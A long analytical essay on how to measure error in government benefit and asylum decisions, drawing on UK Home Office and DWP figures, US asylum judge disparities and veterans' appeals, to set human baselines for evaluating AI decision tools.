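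Complicated rules also make errors more likely. In fiscal year 2024, overpayment accuracy in the Social Security Administration's three large payment programmes was 99.91% for retirement and survivors' benefits, about 99% for Disability Insurance and 90% for SSI. The right amount of SSI can change whenever someone's wages or savings change, while a retirement benefit is much more stable. One agency runs all three programmes, so the quality of its staff probably does not explain the whole gap. Some of these overpayments happen because claimants do not report new earnings, rather than because officials make mistakes. British asylum staff also struggle with complex cases and guidance that keeps changing.

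Officials might improve if they learned which of their decisions were wrong. But after the Home Office moved to a new casework system, it could no longer give its decision-making units data on appeal outcomes. It expected to fix the problem by the end of 2025.

Some of these officials were already using AI. In the same survey, 38% of decision makers had used an approved tool for searching asylum policy, and 15% had used other AI tools. The chief inspector also found that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot improperly in interviews and decision letters. To get a baseline for officials working without a new system, an agency now has to record which tools they were using when it took the sample.

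### Which figures can be compared

The table restates each figure as an error rate.

| Programme and rate | Period and sample | Who reviewed or reported it | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK asylum, 6% | Year to October 2025; 3,040 decisions | Home Office staff; chief inspector | Result probably wrong, or fail error on a special policy |
| UK asylum, 46% (38% on the Home Office's count) | Same period | Home Office staff; chief inspector | Any significant or fail error |
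| UK asylum, 42% | Year to May 2025; sampled decisions | National Audit Office | Any significant or fail error |
| UK asylum, 48% (55% on the inspectors' count) | 2023/24; 998 decisions in the inspectors' count | Home Office staff | Decision below the Home Office's standard |
| UK asylum grants, 79% | August and September 2025; 47 grants | Home Office Chief Casework Team | Too little evidence for a decision |
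| US food assistance, 17% | Fiscal year 2023; refusals, terminations and suspensions | USDA | Decision inaccurate |
| US Disability Insurance, 1.3% | Fiscal year 2024; payments | Social Security Administration | Overpayment |
| US SSI, 10% | Fiscal year 2024; payments | Social Security Administration | Overpayment |

The asylum rates of 38% to 55% measure roughly the same thing, although they cover different periods and teams. They are not comparable with the 17% for food assistance, which includes only decisions that went against a household and excludes faults that did not change the result. The two Social Security rates have even less in common with the rest. The 1.3% leaves out everyone the agency refused, so comparing it with the 6% does not show that American disability officials are more accurate than British asylum officials.

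None of these figures shows what share of eligible people officials turn away. If the Department for Work and Pensions had to limit wrongful refusals to 5% of the people entitled to PIP, it would need that share as its human baseline. To measure it, independent reviewers would have to decide a random sample of claims again, preferably before the department introduced the software.

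## How far officials disagree, and whether consistency is worth having without accuracy

Quality reviews like the Home Office's need a reviewer who knows the right answer, but comparing officials with one another can reveal mistakes without one. If two officials would decide the same claim differently, and the claim has one right answer, one of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. Different decisions on cases that are alike in every relevant way are called inconsistency, or noise. Some of the best evidence of it comes from American asylum cases, because the offices and courts that hear them assign many claims at random.

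### Judges in the same building

At Miami's immigration court in the early 2000s, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of winning asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found this gap in the records of 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. It also studied 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers, who interview applicants first and send most of the claims they don't grant to a judge.

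The eight regional asylum offices handle different mixes of nationalities, so a simple comparison of grant rates could mislead. The researchers therefore kept only countries that produced many claims and a good share of successful ones, and they compared each officer with the average for her own office. They counted an officer as out of line if her grant rate was more than 50% above or below that average. In an office that granted 40% of claims, that meant granting fewer than 20% or more than 60%.

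Two offices granted similar shares of claims on average, 35% and 38%, but 6% of the officers in one were out of line and 35% in the other. In a third office, 51% were out of line. The measure exaggerates this somewhat, because the third office granted only 26% of claims, so an officer who granted 40% counted as out of line.

Chance also explains some of the variation among officers who decided few cases. The same office granted 15% of Chinese claims on average, and the study included officers who had decided as few as 25 such claims. Even if every officer had the same underlying grant rate, about a quarter of those with only 25 claims would be counted as out of line by chance. Of the 52 officers, 31 were out of line, and grant rates ranged from 0% to 68%. A supervisor had reviewed every decision before it was issued, so routine review evidently left much of the disagreement in place.

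Immigration judges still differ widely in how often they grant asylum. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a nonprofit research project, obtains the immigration courts' records and publishes each judge's grant rate over six years. In the series to August 2025, one San Francisco judge granted asylum in 4.8% of cases and another in 97.1%, according to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025). In New York, the rates ranged from 2.6% to 92.4%.

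These are the most extreme judges in each court, and some gap between extremes would appear by chance. If 40 judges all had a true grant rate of 50% and decided 100 cases each, the highest and lowest recorded rates would typically differ by about 20 percentage points, but chance cannot produce a gap of 92 points. Large gaps are also widespread. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* reports that, in the six years to 2016, half of all asylum seekers were in courts where the strictest and most lenient judges differed by at least 56.8 points.

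### Did the judges have the same kinds of cases?

TRAC compares the courts' procedure to a drug trial. If a court assigns cases at random and each judge decides enough of them, every judge should get about the same mix of strong and weak claims. Any large difference in their grant rates must then come from something other than the claims, such as the judges' own leanings.

Judges do not always hear comparable cases. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* warns that courts sometimes give one judge a particular kind of case, such as detained applicants or children. The effect on denial rates can be large. One judge denied 27% of asylum claims at the main New York court and 82% after moving to the court for detained people in the same city. Another denied just under 14% in San Francisco and nearly 95% in Cleveland. The median difference for judges who moved was only about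 9 percentage points, but shifts as large as these make comparisons between courts unreliable.

Changes over time also affect the San Francisco figures. A court randomly assigns only the cases it has at the time. TRAC's series covers six years in which the national grant rate fell from over 50% to 19%, so a judge who heard most of her cases early in the period will look more generous than a colleague who started late, even if they would agree on every case. The 92-point gap therefore probably overstates how far the two San Francisco judges would disagree about the same cases.

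There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because applicants more often abandon or withdraw their claims when they are assigned a strict judge. Statistics that leave out those claims make strict judges look less strict than they are.

The most careful comparison deals with most of these objections. It comes from *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman, 2014), which sets out what such data can reveal about judges' mistakes. Fischman compared judges using only Chinese asylum cases from the New York court in 2003, excluded applicants who had claimed asylum only after the government began deporting them, and counted abandoned claims as losses. In the remaining 2,593 cases, the judges' grant rates ran from 2% to 89%. The rates were spread fairly evenly across that range, so a few eccentric judges cannot explain the result.

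### Disability examiners disagree less

Benefits officials also differ in how strict they are, though apparently by less. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) matched more than 2 million American disability claims decided in 2005 and 2006 to the roughly 8,700 state examiners who first decided them. In most offices a computer gave each new claim to the next available examiner. Managers described a few exceptions, such as sending terminal illness claims to specialists.

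The average examiner allowed 36% of claims. Examiners' rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, partly because they received different kinds of case. Adjusting for claimants' ages, health problems and other characteristics reduced the standard deviation to about 6 points, according to Maestas's testimony to Congress as reported in ThinkAdvisor's *RAND analyst some SSDI examiners are easy graders* (2012). If the adjusted rates follow a bell curve, about one examiner in three is more than 6 points stricter or more lenient than average.

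That is smaller than the asylum figures, but it affects many people. Maestas and colleagues estimate that for 23% of applicants, or about 500,000 claims in two years, the first examiner determined whether they ever received benefits, even after any appeals. Two typical examiners would disagree about fewer claims than that, because the 23% covers everyone whom some examiners would allow and others refuse. People with mental illnesses, younger people and people with low past earnings were especially likely to be in the 23%.

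Garcia‐Gomez (2023), in *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards*, describes the chance of drawing a strict assessor as a risk that disability insurance leaves uninsured. Lower-wage applicants gain from assessors' discretion on average, but which assessor they get also matters more for them. Garcia‐Gomez finds that rule-based evaluation can reduce this variation without eliminating it. Such rules may partly explain why disability examiners differ less than asylum judges, who cannot use a grid to determine whether a frightened witness is lying. Disability examiners have an official list of serious conditions and a grid that combines age, education and work experience. The Social Security Administration introduced the grid in 1978, partly to make decisions more consistent.

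### The least error that disagreement proves

Suppose two judges have equivalent caseloads of 100 claims, and Judge A grants 30 while Judge B grants 70. If both decided the same 100 claims at those rates, they would disagree on at least 40 and could disagree on all 100.

| | Both grant | Only A grants | Only B grants | Both refuse | Claims in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible disagreement | 30 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
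| One case in between | 20 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 60 |
| Most possible disagreement | 0 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 100 |

Out of every 100 claims, Judge B always grants 40 more than Judge A, so B must grant at least 40 that A would refuse. Each claim that only A would grant adds two disagreements, because B must then grant another claim that A would refuse. The two judges therefore disagree about at least 40% of claims, and possibly all of them.

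If each claim has one right answer, exactly one of the two judges is wrong in each of the 40% of claims they dispute. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least 40% and average at least 20%. Judge A might be right every time and Judge B wrong in 40% of cases, or the reverse, or each might be wrong in 20%, and the rate of disagreement would be the same. The error rates are higher still if both judges get some of the same claims wrong, because those claims don't show up as disagreements.

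Since 20% is a minimum, the true average could be much higher. Fischman checked how close such a minimum comes to the actual rate by comparing two US Supreme Court justices, whose disagreements are on record because they vote on the same cases. Over ten years, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62%. They therefore had to disagree in at least 33% of cases, and they actually disagreed in 41%.

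Equal grant rates don't show that judges would grant the same claims. The economist Norris separates how lenient a judge is from how consistently she judges the strength of a case. Two judges with the same standard can grant the same number of claims but choose different ones, because each misjudges some of the files.

Fischman calculated that two of the New York judges picked at random would disagree on between 29% and 52% of the Chinese claims. If every claim had one right answer, at least 20% of the decisions were wrong. If the two San Francisco judges really had similar caseloads, the same arithmetic gives them an average error rate of at least 46%, barely better than tossing a coin.

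In some claims, however, the law permits either result, so neither judge has made a mistake. If 20% of the New York claims were like that, the minimum error rate would fall to 10%. It would reach zero only if the law permitted either result in at least 84% of the claims. That would be extraordinary for a legal test, so some of those asylum decisions were almost certainly wrong.

This result helps with the missing human baseline, because it gives a minimum error rate without reviewers having to mark files. But like the Home Office's scores, it combines wrongful refusals with wrongful grants.

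### A consistent system can be less accurate

Software that applies fixed rules removes disagreement, but language models can give different answers to the same question. Whether removing disagreement also removes error depends on what kind of error there was originally.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, use the example of teams of friends at a shooting arcade. One team's shots cluster around the bull's-eye. Another team's shots cluster off to one side, because a systematic error pushes them all in the same direction. A team whose shots are scattered has noise.

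For awards of money, the two kinds of error add up exactly:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance

The variance is the average squared distance between each award and the officials' own average. Suppose a claimant should get £100 a week, and four officials who read her file would award £90, £90, £110 and £130. Their average is £105, so the systematic error is £5, or 25 when squared. The variance is 275, and the total is 300. A program that always awards £80 is perfectly consistent and has no variance, but its systematic error of £20 gives it a total of 400, which is worse than the officials' 300. It also misses the correct award by more on average, £20 compared with their £15.

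The same thing can happen with yes-or-no decisions. Suppose 400 of 1,000 claims come from entitled people. A program wrongly refuses 150 of these people because it cannot handle records of symptoms that come and go, but it decides every other claim correctly. Human officials have no particular difficulty with such records, but each has an 8% chance of getting any given claim wrong.

| | Program | Officials, on average |
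|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 150 | 32 |
| Wrongful grants | 0 | 48 |
| All wrong decisions | 150 (15%) | 80 (8%) |
| Claims that would get a different answer from a second run or a second official | 0 | about 147 (15%) |

An agency that judged these systems by consistency would choose the program, which is wrong nearly twice as often and refuses almost five times as many entitled people.

When officials decide an amount of money, removing noise always reduces the total error as long as the systematic error stays the same. In yes-or-no decisions, removing noise can increase error. If 60% of officials wrongly refuse a certain type of claim, making everyone follow the majority raises the error rate on those claims from 60% to 100%. Fischman gives an extreme example of a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly and in the same way. Adding a third judge who decides every case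 correctly makes the court less consistent but more accurate.

### Is equal treatment valuable in itself?

None of this troubles someone who thinks consistency matters for its own sake. Daniel Kahneman called the Miami gap "a scandal" in an interview for Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*. Cass Sunstein, his co-author, compares disability claimants' situation to a lottery in The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023). Both reactions make sense even to someone who doesn't know which of the judges was right.

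The argument behind them starts from the premise, which few people dispute, that the state should treat two people alike if their claims are alike in every relevant way. Which judge hears a claim is not a relevant difference. If one Colombian wins and another loses because a clerk gave their files to different judges, the state has treated the second worse for no good reason. On this view, she has a complaint even if the law would have allowed either result.

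Critics question whether the difference in treatment is itself the wrong. Suppose both Colombians are refugees. The second one's real complaint is that the court refused her asylum when she qualified, and she would have the same complaint if there had been no first applicant. The court could treat them equally by refusing both, but that would help nobody and would send a second refugee back into danger. If equality were valuable in itself, this outcome would have at least something good about it, and it is hard to see what.

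The objection is convincing where the law gives one right answer. It is weaker for claims that could reasonably go either way, such as that of the 55-year-old with a bad back. Neither granting nor refusing her claim would be a mistake, but if she is refused, she can still ask why someone with the same condition, age and work history gets a pension. The larger the share of such claims in a programme, the more consistency is worth having for its own sake.

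Consistency also makes decisions predictable, which helps people plan. A business can often tolerate a bad rule if it knows what the rule is, but a refugee who has already fled gains much less from knowing in advance that she will lose.

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe accuracy as the goal and noise as one part of error, and they do not ask anyone to give up accuracy for consistency. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein (2022) sees great promise in algorithms for government agencies but accepts that an algorithm can encode discrimination if its inputs, or the outcomes it predicts, are products of discrimination. The case for software in both works therefore depends on its systematic error being small, which an agency has to measure separately from its consistency.

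### The case for living with disparity

Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (2008) summarises the immigration-law scholar Stephen Legomsky's response to the asylum findings. Legomsky agreed that consistency matters, but he feared that politicians would try to "rein in" the judges, perhaps by firing the outliers, and that this would badly damage their already weak independence. He concluded that people sometimes have to "learn to live with unequal justice" because the alternatives are worse.

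Legomsky's argument also depends on the premise that gentler methods would not achieve much. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also opposed quotas for judges, but they had more faith in better training and stronger appeals. Fischman reports that Legomsky expected only marginal improvements from such measures, partly because he thought that many asylum cases have no single right answer.

In 2006 the US attorney general ordered a review of the disparities between immigration judges, and the immigration courts later introduced more training, mentoring and supervision. TRAC found smaller gaps between judges in fiscal years 2008 to 2010. Over the next six years the gaps widened again in 12 of the 16 courts it followed, and across all 16 they grew by an average of 27%. On this rough test, Legomsky seems to have been right that the gains would be limited, although the courts also faced growing pressure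 from a backlog of cases.

Legomsky's objection would still apply if an agency used software to make its decisions uniform. The agency would not have to fire anyone, but it would have to choose the standard that the software applies. The power to shape decisions, which Legomsky did not want politicians to have over judges, would pass to whoever sets or approves that standard. If the standard were too strict, no lenient official would remain to decide otherwise.

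### When everyone gets the same mistake

Philosophers who write about software for hiring and lending have a related worry that if every employer uses the same screening program, its mistakes will shut the same person out everywhere. A manager who rejects someone for a silly reason does little lasting harm, because the applicant can try elsewhere and other managers will have different reasons for rejecting people. The shared program can still pass the standard statistical tests of fairness between groups, because those tests do not check whether it keeps rejecting the same individuals.

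Government claims differ from jobs in two ways. A private employer is mostly free to choose by odd criteria, but an official has to apply the conditions in the law, so even a single arbitrary refusal wrongs the claimant. And a rejected job applicant can try other employers, while the warehouse worker with arthritis can only challenge the refusal or claim the same benefit again from the same department.

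Those few extra chances help only if they are independent of the first decision. In the example of the 1,000 claims, an entitled person whom an official wrongly refuses has a 92% chance of success if a second official looks at her claim afresh. The 150 people with fluctuating symptoms have no chance if the same program decides again, and their position is hardly better if a human decides the second time but relies on the program's summary of their medical notes.

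One proposal for hiring software is to add some randomness, so that the same people do not lose every time. In a claims office, that would recreate the lottery that made asylum decisions so troubling. It would be better if the second decision came from someone who reads the original evidence and has not seen the program's output.

Uniform mistakes are easier to find and correct than scattered human errors. A small sample can expose them, as with the automated letters to veterans' families, and the agency can then correct them all together instead of searching file by file. But this helps only if someone acts on the finding, and the veterans' agency left its fault in place for more than five years after an analyst reported it. Such common-cause errors, which all come from one faulty rule, data source or model, can affect a great many people in that time.

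### 94% denials in June 2026

American immigration judges now agree more than they used to on refusing asylum. In June 2026 they denied 94% of the claims they decided and granted asylum to 771 people, or 5.5%, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026).

A grant rate that low limits how often judges can disagree, because two judges can disagree only on a claim that one of them would grant. If all judges drew from the same pool of cases and granted 5.5% on average, two picked at random would disagree on at most 11% of claims. The New York judges of 2003 disagreed on at least 29%.

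Part of the change came from replacing judges. TRAC counted 279 judges who were fired or resigned during fiscal years 2025 and 2026, about 38% of those employed at the end of fiscal year 2024. About 5% left each year under the previous administration. Only 43% of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal year 2026 had been serving before President Trump took office.

The judges who stayed also became stricter. TRAC followed 130 who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points. They may have been responding to pressure after seeing colleagues lose their jobs. They may also have heard weaker cases or applied new policies, and TRAC lists the type of case, detention and current policy among the factors that affect a judge's rate. The national decline in grant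 rates began under President Biden, when the rate fell from over 50% to 32%, so the firings cannot explain all of it.

The method for comparing two judges can also be used to compare two dates. In August 2024 the courts granted 38.2% of claims, nearly 33 percentage points more than in June 2026. If the claims and the law had been the same on both dates, at least about a third of the claims would have had a different result, and the average error rate across the two months would be at least 16%. Some of those errors could be wrongful grants from 2024, but agreement among the judges of 2026 does not by itself show that they are more accurate.

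Suppose that, of every 1,000 people whose claims the courts decided that month, 55 were refugees. Judges who granted those 55 claims and refused the rest would have made no mistakes. If 300 were refugees, judges who granted only 55 claims would have wrongly refused at least 245 refugees, or 82% of them, even though they would have agreed with one another just as often.

A small gap between judges' denial rates is poor evidence of good judgement. In 12 of the 48 courts that TRAC compared in the six years to 2016, the strictest and most lenient judges' denial rates were less than 10 percentage points apart. In six of those 12, every judge compared denied at least 90% of claims. These courts often heard only detained applicants, whose cases may have been weaker, so the high denial rates do not prove that the judges were wrong.

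An agency that wanted better evidence could give the same files to several officials, working separately, before and after it introduced a new tool or policy. It could then fully investigate a random sample of those files and check the officials' decisions against its findings. If officials agreed more often after the change but made just as many mistakes, the change would only have made their errors more uniform.

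## What appeals reveal about errors and what they hide

In November 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked the government what proportion of PIP assessments tribunals overturn. DWP replied that tribunals had overturned 3% of first decisions between April 2021 and March 2026. According to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), claimants won 67% of the PIP appeals that tribunals cleared at a hearing between April and June 2026. Both figures are correct, but neither is the share of PIP decisions that were wrong. DWP divided by all first decisions, including awards that nobody wanted to challenge, while the 67% covers only people who took their case to a hearing.

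### What 200 appeals can prove about 1,000 refusals

The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that claimants challenge. The reversal rate is the share of decided appeals that they win. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 claims, 200 of the claimants appeal, and the tribunal finds for 100 of them. The appeal rate is 20% and the reversal rate is 50%. If the tribunal is always right, the appeals prove this much:

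| | Refusals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 100 | 100 |
| Appealed and upheld | 100 | 0 |
| Never appealed | 800 | Anywhere from 0 to 800 |
| Total | 1,000 | Anywhere from 100 to 900 |

Between 10% and 90% of the refusals were therefore wrong. The 50% reversal rate would match the error rate for all refusals only if the office had wrongly refused people who did not appeal as often as people who did.

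The same calculation works for any office. If *a* is the appeal rate and *r* the reversal rate, then:

lowest possible share of wrong refusals = *a* × *r*

highest possible share = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*)

The gap between the two is 1 − *a*, the share of refusals that nobody appealed. Better judges cannot narrow it, because that requires information about the 800 people who did not appeal.

Both rates can also change while the number of mistakes stays the same. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 refusals are wrong, and a charity opens an advice desk near the office. Now 400 people appeal and 220 win. The reversal rate rises from 50% to 55%, and the share of all refusals that the tribunal reverses more than doubles. A confusing refusal letter could lower both rates and make the office look better.

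### PIP decisions that DWP changes before a hearing

DWP publishes separate figures for first decisions on a claim and for later reviews of an existing award. Both sets cover decisions that followed an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025, with appeals counted up to March 2026.

| | First decisions | Award reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant appealed, out of all decisions | 7% | 4% |
| DWP gave way before the hearing, out of appeals | 19% | 45% |
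| Claimant won, out of appeals decided at a hearing | 65% | 80% |
| Tribunal overturned, out of all decisions | 3% | 1% |

The 7% appeal rate understates how often unhappy claimants appeal, because it counts everyone who got an award among those who could have appealed. DWP refused 46 of every 100 claimants outright. If all 7 appeals had come from that group, about 15% of those refused would have appealed. The true share is lower, because some of the appeals came from people who wanted a higher award.

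The 3% also leaves out DWP's own corrections. DWP changed the award in 16% of completed reconsiderations and conceded nearly a fifth of appeals. Including these raises the share of first decisions later changed to roughly 7%, although this counts a person twice if they gained a little at reconsideration and more on appeal. On award reviews, DWP conceded more appeals than it lost at hearings.

An agency's reversal rate at hearings depends partly on how many appeals it concedes beforehand. DWP conceded 37% of appeals against first decisions from 2020/21, but only 17% of those from 2024/25. If it stops conceding cases it would lose, it will lose more hearings, even if its case managers decide claims as well as before. The reversal rate can also fall without any judge deciding differently, because tribunal statisticians recently began to count benefit appeals withdrawn or struck out on the day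 of the hearing as cleared at a hearing.

### Who appeals and who drops out

To appeal, a claimant has to understand the refusal letter, meet a deadline and keep going for months. Benefit appeals that ended between April and June 2026 had taken 37 weeks on average. Claimants did not appeal after about two-thirds of completed reconsiderations of first PIP decisions. Some had got what they wanted, and some probably accepted that they did not qualify, but others may have been too ill or discouraged to continue.

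This selection can distort the reversal rate in either direction. Advisers encourage people with strong cases to appeal, so the refusals that reach a tribunal may be more likely to be wrong than the average refusal. But the people least able to cope with an appeal may be those with the most serious disabilities. Appeal figures alone do not show which effect is larger.

Many people who do appeal never get a ruling. In the same quarter, judges decided 45% of the immigration and asylum appeals that ended. 29% were withdrawn, and the tribunal struck out 17% because nobody had paid the fee, up from 9% a year earlier. The remaining 9% were invalid or late. Claimants won 39% of the asylum appeals that judges decided.

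Either side can end an appeal by withdrawing, and the published figures do not show which side did. The newsletter *A quick one from me on the stats* argues that claimants have little incentive to withdraw, so many withdrawals probably happened because the Home Office realised it could not defend its refusal. Of every 100 asylum appeals that ended in July to September 2025, judges decided 49, of which claimants won about 19, and another 37 were withdrawn. Claimants therefore beat the original refusal in somewhere between 19 of the 100 appeals, if they made all the withdrawals themselves, and 56, if the Home Office made them all. Even when the Home Office abandons a refusal, the claimant may not be granted asylum, because officials can decide the claim again and refuse it for better reasons.

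Following claims to their latest outcome avoids the problem of unexplained withdrawals. The Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* (2026) does this for claims made between 2007 and 2022. The grant rate was on average 20 percentage points higher at the latest decision than at the first, with a range of 8 to 29 points depending on the year of the claim. If the Home Office first refused 60 of every 100 claimants, a 20-point rise would mean that about a third of those refusals eventually became grants.

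That is hard to reconcile with the 6% of recent asylum decisions that Home Office reviewers put in their worst category. The comparison isn't exact, because the years differ, the later grants include other kinds of permission to stay as well as refugee protection, and some of them rest on events after the refusal. But the difference is large enough to suggest that internal reviewers miss many wrongful refusals.

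### New evidence, later events and changes in the law

A claimant can win an appeal because the tribunal heard something that the first official did not. DWP records one reason for each PIP decision that a tribunal overturns, and it gave Parliament the totals in February 2024.

| Recorded reason | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 (to September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New documents | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| Claimant's spoken evidence | 54% | 43% | 37% |
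| Different conclusion on substantially the same facts | 18% | 41% | 56% |
| Other | 12% | 12% | 6% |

New documents now account for almost none of the reversals. This may be partly because DWP began contacting claimants for more evidence during reconsideration in 2019, although their share was already falling before then.

Spoken evidence is harder to classify. The warehouse worker might tell the tribunal that she can lift a pan only on good days. If the assessor never asked about bad days, DWP should have had this evidence, and the refusal was an outcome error. If the assessor did ask and she didn't mention them, the refusal was reasonable on the evidence DWP could get.

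The 56% comes closest to showing that DWP was wrong, because the tribunal had much the same facts. Still, some of these cases could reasonably have gone either way. Only dissatisfied claimants appeal, so the close cases that reach tribunals are mostly ones that DWP decided against the claimant.

Late evidence is a bigger factor for American veterans. CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* explains that lawyers generally cannot take part until VBA has made its first decision. Veterans who are refused can file a supplemental claim with new evidence. They filed about 50,000 of these in fiscal year 2019 and 686,000 in 2025, and roughly half won the veteran at least part of what they wanted. Many of these claims may have succeeded because the original file lacked evidence, rather than because VBA misjudged a complete one.

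Legal systems also differ in the date at which a tribunal considers the claimant's circumstances. A PIP tribunal has to consider them as they were on the date of DWP's decision. In *MU v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* (2025), the Upper Tribunal held that a tribunal could not use a claimant's improvement after that date as a reason to limit an award to a fixed period. An American Social Security judge considers the claimant's condition up to the day of the judge's own decision. These judges have in recent years awarded benefits in roughly half of the disability cases they decide, but a claimant whose back got worse after the refusal can win even if the refusal was correct when it was made. The PIP reversal rate is therefore closer to a measure of error than the American one.

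Asylum judges in Britain assess the danger to a claimant at the date of the hearing. Asylum appeals that ended between April and June 2026 had taken 72 weeks on average, and a country can change a great deal in that time. The Home Office granted 98% of Syrian claims in the year to June 2025 and 10% in the following year.

Courts can also change how a rule is read. Suppose DWP refuses a claim in March under the usual reading, a higher court gives the rule a wider reading in June, and a tribunal applies that reading in September to overturn the refusal. English courts generally treat such a ruling as stating what the law always was, so the refusal was wrong. But the case manager could not have known that, and a tool following the same guidance would have made the same mistake. A jump in reversals after such a ruling would therefore be little evidence of how well either decides claims.

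### Wrong tribunals and unchallenged grants

The range of 10% to 90% assumed that the tribunal made no mistakes. In the Upper Tribunal's *YC v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* (2026), a lower tribunal had done its own research, got a wrong answer and used it to judge the claimant's credibility without giving the claimant a chance to respond. If the tribunal in the example got up to 20 of its 200 appeals wrong, the office could have made between 80 and 120 mistakes in those cases, and the possible share of wrong refusals would range from 8% to 92%. Tribunal error therefore adds much less uncertainty than the 800 refusals that were never appealed.

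These figures leave out almost all wrongful grants, because claimants don't appeal when they receive money they weren't entitled to. An office could bring its reversal rate to zero by granting every claim. If an agency judged a new tool only by its reversals, the developers could improve its score by making the tool more generous, even if it became no more accurate.

### When the department reviews itself

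For many immigration decisions, Britain has replaced the independent appeal with an administrative review, in which Home Office staff check whether a colleague made a mistake. Asylum claimants kept their right of appeal. *An inspection of Administrative Reviews* (Tuckett, 2026) is the published report on these reviews, although its foreword gives the views of David Bolt, Tuckett's predecessor as chief inspector.

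Someone had suggested to the inspectors that the share of decisions overturned on review indicated the quality of the original decisions. Bolt accepted this only if the reviews were reliable and dissatisfied applicants saw them as an efficient and effective remedy. The reviews were not efficient. The Home Office originally promised a result within 28 days but dropped that standard in 2021, and the government's website now warns of waits of 12 months or more.

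Under the Home Office's rules, a long wait could affect the overturn rate. The Home Office treats a review as withdrawn if the applicant leaves the country, asks for her passport back to travel, or makes a new application. Someone with a strong case may do any of these during a year of waiting, and her refusal will then never count as overturned. The reviewer can also uphold a refusal but withdraw some of the reasons or substitute new ones. In an overturn rate, that would count as a success for the original official, even if the reviewer kept none of the original reasons.

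Bolt's two conditions apply equally to tribunals and to any review of decisions made with AI. They also matter for asylum, because the government has been considering replacing some asylum appeals with an administrative process that would be independent of the Home Office.

### The Board of Veterans' Appeals and its 94%

Appeals are an imperfect signal of error, but an agency's own accuracy score can be unreliable too. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears challenges to VBA's decisions, reported accuracy of between 91% and 95% for over a decade. The score came from its quality review programme. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) found that the programme had no appreciable effect on appeals to the court above the Board or on reversals. The test was strong because the Board chose draft decisions for review at random, so reviewed and unreviewed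 cases should have been alike apart from the review.

SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from the Stanford institute where Ho works, reports that when reviewers had found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court still sent it back nearly three-quarters of the time. Accuracy could still be 94%, because only some veterans appeal. If they appealed 8 of every 100 decisions and the court returned 6, the other 94 might all be sound. But the reviewers had found no error in the decisions the court returned, so they were applying a weaker standard than the court.

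Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, described that standard to Congress for its watchdog, the Government Accountability Office. Reviewers counted only errors they considered "undebatable", and both the team's chief and most of the team had to agree. In fiscal year 2022 the Board's accuracy score was 91.9% under its newer appeals process, while from 2019 to 2022 the court returned all or part of more than 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed. About three-quarters of the court's recorded reasons for returning cases concerned inadequate explanations, on which lawyers can easily disagree.

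The Board objected that the law does not define an adequate explanation, which gives the court broad discretion to return cases. It also pointed out that the two sides' lawyers often agree to send a case back before a judge has examined it. This is a good reason not to count every returned case as an outcome error, but it is a weaker defence of the accuracy score, because court officials said such agreements generally involve an admission that the department made a mistake or needs more information.

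The programme also could do little to correct the errors it found. A score above 91% means reviewers flagged fewer than one draft in ten, so fixing every flagged error would still have left most decisions unchanged. Judges were free to ignore the reviewers, and Curda found that the Board did not track whether they made the corrections. The Board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years she examined.

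In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. Ames knew the programme from the inside because he used to run the Board's quality review office. If a law required an AI tool to be 94% accurate but let the agency define an error, the agency could likewise meet the requirement with an appearance of accuracy.

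### Making appeals a usable signal

The most useful addition would be a random audit of refusals that nobody appealed. In the example, independent reviewers could reinvestigate 200 of the 800 unappealed refusals without seeing the first official's conclusion or any software's recommendation. If they found 30 wrong, or 15%, the best estimate for all 800 would be 120. Adding the 100 refusals that the tribunal reversed gives 220 wrong refusals out of 1,000, or 22%. Allowing for sampling error, the likely range is about 18% to 26%, compared with 10% to 90% from appeals alone.

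Some of the 200 people will have moved or will not answer letters. If reviewers could not resolve 20 of the cases, the range would widen by about 8 percentage points but would still be a large improvement. The agency would also have to pay anyone the audit found had been wrongly refused. Finding wrongful grants would require a separate sample of granted claims.

Tribunals and agencies could also record more precisely why each reversal happened. They could use separate codes for evidence that did not exist at the time of the original decision, evidence the agency should have requested, a change in the law, and a different reading of the same facts. If an official used software, the record should include the version and whether the software's summary left out or misstated anything important.

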